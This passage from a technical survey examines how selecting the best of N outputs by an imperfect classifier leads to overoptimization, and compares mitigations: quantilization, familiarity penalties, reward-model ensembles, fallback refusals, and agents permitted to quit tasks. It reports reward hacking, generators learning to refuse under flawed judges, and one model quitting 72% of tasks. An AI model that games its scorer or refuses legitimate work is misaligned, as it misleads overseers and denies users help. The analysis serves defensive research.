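Khalaf and colleagues use HedgeTune to choose N, λ or μ. It takes a sample of candidates with both classifier scores and true judgments, and converts the scores to ranks. It then finds the setting at which a little more selection no longer changes the average true value. For best-of-N, it does this by solving the equation given earlier for the hacking threshold. For soft best-of-N, it finds the setting at which rank and true value are no longer correlated among candidates weighted by their chance of selection.

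The procedure needs true judgments because the classifier's average winning score rises with N whether the outputs are getting better or worse, so the scores can't be used to locate the peak. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger reward model or a language-model judge could supply the judgments in a one-time calibration. This takes few resources, but the procedure can't then detect any error that the judge shares with the classifier.

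HedgeTune also assumes that the true value has at most one peak, but the earlier counterexample shows that this isn't always the case. A designer who has the labels can avoid this problem by calculating the average true value at every N and looking at the whole curve.

### Sampling from the top fraction

Quantilization fixes the selection pressure in advance. A quantilizer ranks the possible actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q of the base distribution. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, proposed it for agents whose goals leave out something their operators care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a system told to make money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't account for whether it causes a crash.

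A quantilizer makes each action in the top fraction q 1/q times as likely as before and never chooses the rest, so the expected amount of any harm is at most 1/q times its amount under the base distribution. This bound covers severity as well as frequency. If the generator's outputs cause 0.6 units of harm on average, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 causes at most 1.2 on average, whatever mistakes the classifier makes. A system can apply this method by drawing 100 candidates and picking one of the ten best at random, which multiplies expected harm by at most 10.

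Choosing at random from the top tenth gives up part of the gain. With the normally distributed values and errors used earlier, it raises the true value by 1.24, compared with 1.77 for the best of 100. The bound is also relative to the generator's own behavior, so it offers little protection if an ordinary draw is already dangerous.

The bound weakens quickly when an agent needs several steps to cause harm. With q = 0.1, a single harmful action can become at most 10 times as likely each time the agent acts, but a particular three-step sequence can become up to 1,000 times as likely. The bound therefore gives much less protection against a harmful plan whose steps each look acceptable.

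Huang and colleagues reach a similar limit with a different method. Their sampler uses the weights that Wachi and colleagues later applied after a safety filter, so β limits the selection pressure however large N is. Huang and colleagues prove that the sampler does not get worse as N grows and that no method with the same information has a better worst-case guarantee.

The table compares all these rules on the earlier example with errors at the very top. Suppose the 39% of candidates that are plainly bad score 0.1, the 60% that are acceptable score 0.9, and the 1% that are overrated score 1. The table assumes a large supply of candidates for the last three methods.

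| Method | Best setting here | Bad outputs | Too much pressure | Bad outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict best-of-N | N = 5 | 5.8% | N = 100 | 63% |
| Best-of-Poisson | 6.3 draws on average | 7.6% | 100 draws on average | 63% |
| Soft best-of-N | λ = 6.5 | 3.4% | λ = 50 | 71% |
| Random choice from the top fraction | q = 61% | 1.6% | q = 2% | 50% |
| Sampler of Huang and colleagues | β = 0.48 | 1.8% | β = 0.01 | 11% |

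Best-of-Poisson does worse than a fixed N because it sometimes draws only one or two candidates. Soft best-of-N leaves plainly bad candidates a small chance of being selected. The last two rules exclude those candidates and pick almost evenly among the rest, so they come close to the 1.6% that a well-placed threshold achieves. None of the five methods can detect when the classifier has overrated a candidate, and choosing any of the good settings in the table requires knowing where the classifier's errors are.

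### Distrusting unfamiliar candidates

*From Curiosity to Caution*, by Yu, Wu and Block, criticizes the sampler of Huang and colleagues (who include Block) as too conservative. The sampler rarely beat best-of-N with the best choice of N, because it limits all departures from the base distribution equally, including those that lead to better answers. The paper's own method instead penalizes individual candidates that look unfamiliar.

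To detect these candidates, the researchers trained a small second network, the predictor, to reproduce the long list of numbers that a reward model computes internally before it scores a response. They trained it on ordinary responses, sampled from the generator on training problems, so its error is larger on unusual responses. The method subtracts a multiple of the squared error from the reward and picks the candidate with the highest result. Training the predictor requires prompts but no human labels.

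The tests used a 3-billion-parameter Llama generator and up to 512 answers per problem. The predictor was trained only on GSM8K problems, so the other two test sets measure how well it transfers. Each cell gives accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
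| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

At N = 512 on GSM8K, adding the penalty raises accuracy by 9.6 percentage points over the reward model alone, which is a large improvement. The paper's figure of 15.5% is a relative gain, and it compares the new method at its best N with the reward model at its worst. According to the paper's text, accuracy with the penalty rises at every N tested, but in its table, accuracy falls by 1.5 points after the peak.

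On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model worked best. An accuracy of 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard is far below what guessing would achieve on many of its tasks, so the reward model probably gave high scores to answers in a form that the grading didn't accept. In one of the paper's examples, which fits this explanation, a long, wrong answer that didn't follow the required format ranked first of 1,000 by reward and 996th after the penalty. Familiarity is a good guide to whether an answer follows a format, because most answers do.

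A penalty on unusual responses can miss norm violations that look ordinary. Delphi's approval of genocide "if it creates jobs" depends on a phrase that is common in harmless text, and a response that opens with a refusal before complying begins like many safe ones. If a user's prompt makes the generator produce harmful answers often, those answers won't look unusual. The penalty may also remove acceptable text on rare subjects or in rare dialects, which toxicity filters already reject too often. It should work best where safe replies follow a few standard patterns and harmful ones don't.

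A partly successful penalty has a limited effect. If it catches half of the overrated 1% in the example above, overrated candidates still make up 39% of the winners at N = 100, and the share returns to 63% at N = 200. *From Curiosity to Caution* predicts that its results will carry over to safety tasks but tests only reasoning tasks.

A more elaborate predictor reproduced the reward model's numbers more accurately but made selection slightly worse, apparently because it could also reproduce them for unusual responses. Unfamiliarity also has to be measured using features that matter to the scorer. The traditional version of this technique, which trains the predictor to match a random network, reached at most 74.9% on GSM8K at N = 512.

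### Using several scorers

If scorers make different mistakes, a candidate that one of them overrates may get a lower score from the others. A system can average their scores or, more cautiously, use the lowest. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested ensembles of reward models both for training a generator and for choosing among finished answers. The ensembles reduced overoptimization and did better than single models. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members shared a pretrained model and differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. But some kinds of reward hacking persisted in every ensemble because all the members made the same errors.

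Correlated errors limit how much averaging scorers can help. Suppose each scorer's error has variance 1 and any two errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five scorers lowers the variance to 0.6, and adding more cannot lower it below 0.5. In the earlier normal example at N = 100, the true value of the winner rises from 1.77 with one scorer to 1.98 with five and 2.05 with infinitely many. Five scorers with independent errors would raise it to 2.29.

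Two recent papers support the same conclusion. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that building evaluators from different seeds or models doesn't guarantee that they make different errors on the outputs that optimization finds. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) studies generators trained with a language-model judge as the reward. When judges wrongly reject the same kind of correct answer, the generator learns to refuse, and using a jury of several judges doesn't prevent this. This study concerns training and false rejections, so it is only indirect evidence about best-of-N, but it shows that a majority of judges can be confidently wrong in the same direction.

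The overlap between Jev and Llama Guard 3 gives a rough idea of how much combining harm classifiers would help. Llama Guard 3 shared half of Jev's confident false acceptances, so requiring both to pass would remove only the other half. If the remaining errors still receive the very highest scores, halving their number lets N about double for the same risk of selecting one.

Norm classifiers can also make the same errors because they share training labels. Two models trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank learn from the same crowdworkers' judgments, even if their pretraining differs. To get different errors, a designer may need labels from different people and about different situations. Giving more classifiers a veto also discards more acceptable text. If four independent classifiers each reject 10% of acceptable candidates, together they reject about 34%.

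### Adding a way out

All the methods described so far must return one of the candidates, even if every one is bad. A system can instead include a fallback, which is a fixed response known to be harmless, such as a refusal. *Safety Game* (Nguyen and Tran-Thanh, 2026) scores each candidate for helpfulness and risk relative to this fallback. It then solves a small optimization problem to find the mixture of candidates with the highest average helpfulness whose average extra risk stays within a budget. The system samples its answer from this mixture, or returns the fallback if the optimization fails.

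The test used 440 unsafe instructions, each with 16 existing responses that people had labelled as refusing or complying. Using Llama Guard 3 for the risk scores, the method chose a safe response for 419 instructions. Filtering by a fixed threshold and choosing the most helpful remaining response did so for 338 at the best threshold tried. The paper says no threshold could do as well as the method, but the test covered only thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, and a stricter one might close part of the gap.

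The result depends heavily on the scores. When models rated the candidates themselves, the share of harmful choices fell to 5.1% for one Llama model, against 27.2% for the best alternative. For a much smaller Llama model, the share was 41.5%, worse than all six alternatives. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh attribute this to poor calibration. Their safety guarantee requires a limit on the largest error in any risk score, and a designer can seldom know that limit.

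Limiting an average also has a drawback that a filter doesn't. In the version where models rate candidates themselves, the risk scores are logarithms of probabilities. Suppose the fallback has an estimated risk of 1%, one candidate has 0.01%, and another is certain to be harmful. On the logarithmic scale, the fallback lies midway between the two candidates, so an even mixture of them adds no risk by this measure, even though it would produce the harmful answer half the time. Using probabilities instead of logarithms would prevent this failure, though a mixture could still include a risky answer at a low rate.

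The version with a strict risk budget was tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. With the small model, it returned the fallback for 38% of questions, and its truthfulness score rose from 46.2% to 51.4%. With a larger model, it returned the fallback for 17%, and the score rose from 47.7% to 50.4%. The score compares an answer's wording with true and false reference answers, so it doesn't measure how many users got the help they wanted.

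Agents can also have the option to quit a task. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and door locks. The instructions were harmless but left out something important. In one case, the user asked the agent to send all their Bitcoin to an address in a note, but the note contained two. Some agents had permission to quit, and others had explicit instructions to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information.

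On a scale from 0 to 3, just permitting models to quit raised safety by an average of 0.17, and explicit instructions raised it by 0.40. Helpfulness fell by only 0.03 with the instructions, but this average includes several models that rarely quit. For the six proprietary models, safety rose by 0.64 and helpfulness fell by about 0.10.

| Model | Tasks quit | Change in safety | Change in helpfulness |
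| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | +1.22 | −0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | +0.97 | −0.31 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | +0.33 | −0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | −0.04 | +0.03 |

Claude 4 Sonnet could abandon 72% of its tasks and keep its helpfulness score only because it was already doing badly at them, scoring about 1 out of 3 without the option to quit. Quitting would reduce helpfulness more on clear, ordinary requests, but the experiment included none. In addition, another language model simulated the tools and gave all the scores.

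Letting a best-of-N system abstain when no candidate passes the classifier protects less as N grows. Suppose a situation has no acceptable option, and the classifier wrongly passes 1% of candidates. The system will abstain 95% of the time at N = 5 but only 37% of the time at N = 100. Abstaining matters most in such situations, which are also where a long search is most likely to turn up an unacceptable candidate that passes.

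### Choosing N from labelled winners

Each of these methods has a setting that depends on the classifier's errors among the outputs it scores highest. A designer can measure those errors directly by having people label the outputs that selection would return.

The first step is to collect prompts like those the system will meet, including hard ones, and draw as many candidates for each as the largest N under consideration. The highest-scoring of the first N candidates is what the system would return at that N, so the same candidates can be used for N = 1, 2, 4 and so on. People then label these selected candidates without seeing the scores or the value of N. Another classifier shouldn't replace the human labelers, since it may share the norm classifier's errors.

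When N doubles, the old winner is still the winner half the time. Doubling from N = 1 to N = 256 therefore gives nine values of N but on average only five different winners per prompt. With 300 prompts, people would have to label about 1,500 texts, while the other 75,000 or so candidates need only a classifier score.

Three hundred prompts is a reasonable minimum. If 1% of the outputs at some N are false acceptances, a sample of m labelled outputs has a 1 − 0.99^m chance of including at least one, which reaches 95% at m = 299. Finding none in 300 therefore suggests that the rate is below about 1%, but doesn't show that it is zero.

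Selection makes the most dangerous errors easier to find, because bad candidates that outscore everything else win whenever they are drawn. If 1% of the generator's candidates are of this kind, the chance that m winners, each chosen from N candidates, include none of them is 0.99^(N×m). A 95% chance of finding at least one therefore takes about 300 draws in total, which means labelling 60 winners at N = 5, 19 at N = 16 or 3 at N = 100. These figures hold if such candidates are equally common for every prompt. If they occur for only one prompt in ten, a designer needs about 29 prompts just to have a 95% chance of including an affected one.

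Detecting a problem takes fewer labels than measuring its size. Reliably distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 2% rate would take about 2,300 human-labeled outputs at each N, with a separate sample for each N. A curve based on 300 prompts can show a collapse or a large gain, but not a small decline.

The designer can also use the same candidates to estimate the slope of the ROC curve near the origin, which matters because 63% of winners at N = 100 come from the top 1% of the base distribution. The designer ranks each prompt's candidates by score, and people label a sample from the top 1% and another from the next 9%. The curve's average slope in each band is the odds that a candidate there is acceptable, divided by the odds for the base distribution. Suppose the base odds are 1.5 to 1, and people find 6 bad candidates among 300 in the lower band and 15 among 300 in the top band. The slope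 is then about 33 in the lower band and 13 in the top one. A slope that falls toward the origin is the warning sign for overoptimization, although this difference is only about two standard errors.

The designer should choose the smallest N for which the share of outputs that people label acceptable is about as high as the best measured. A larger N brings no measurable benefit, while a rare, untested failure could become more frequent in proportion to N. Because the measurements are noisy, an N may score highest by luck, so the designer should confirm the choice on a fresh set of prompts. If some violations are much worse than others, people should grade severity too, because total harm can rise while the failure rate falls.

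The chosen N applies only to the system as tested. Changing the generator, or the reward model in a filter-then-rank system, requires new labels. For an agent, people have to label whole runs at each N.
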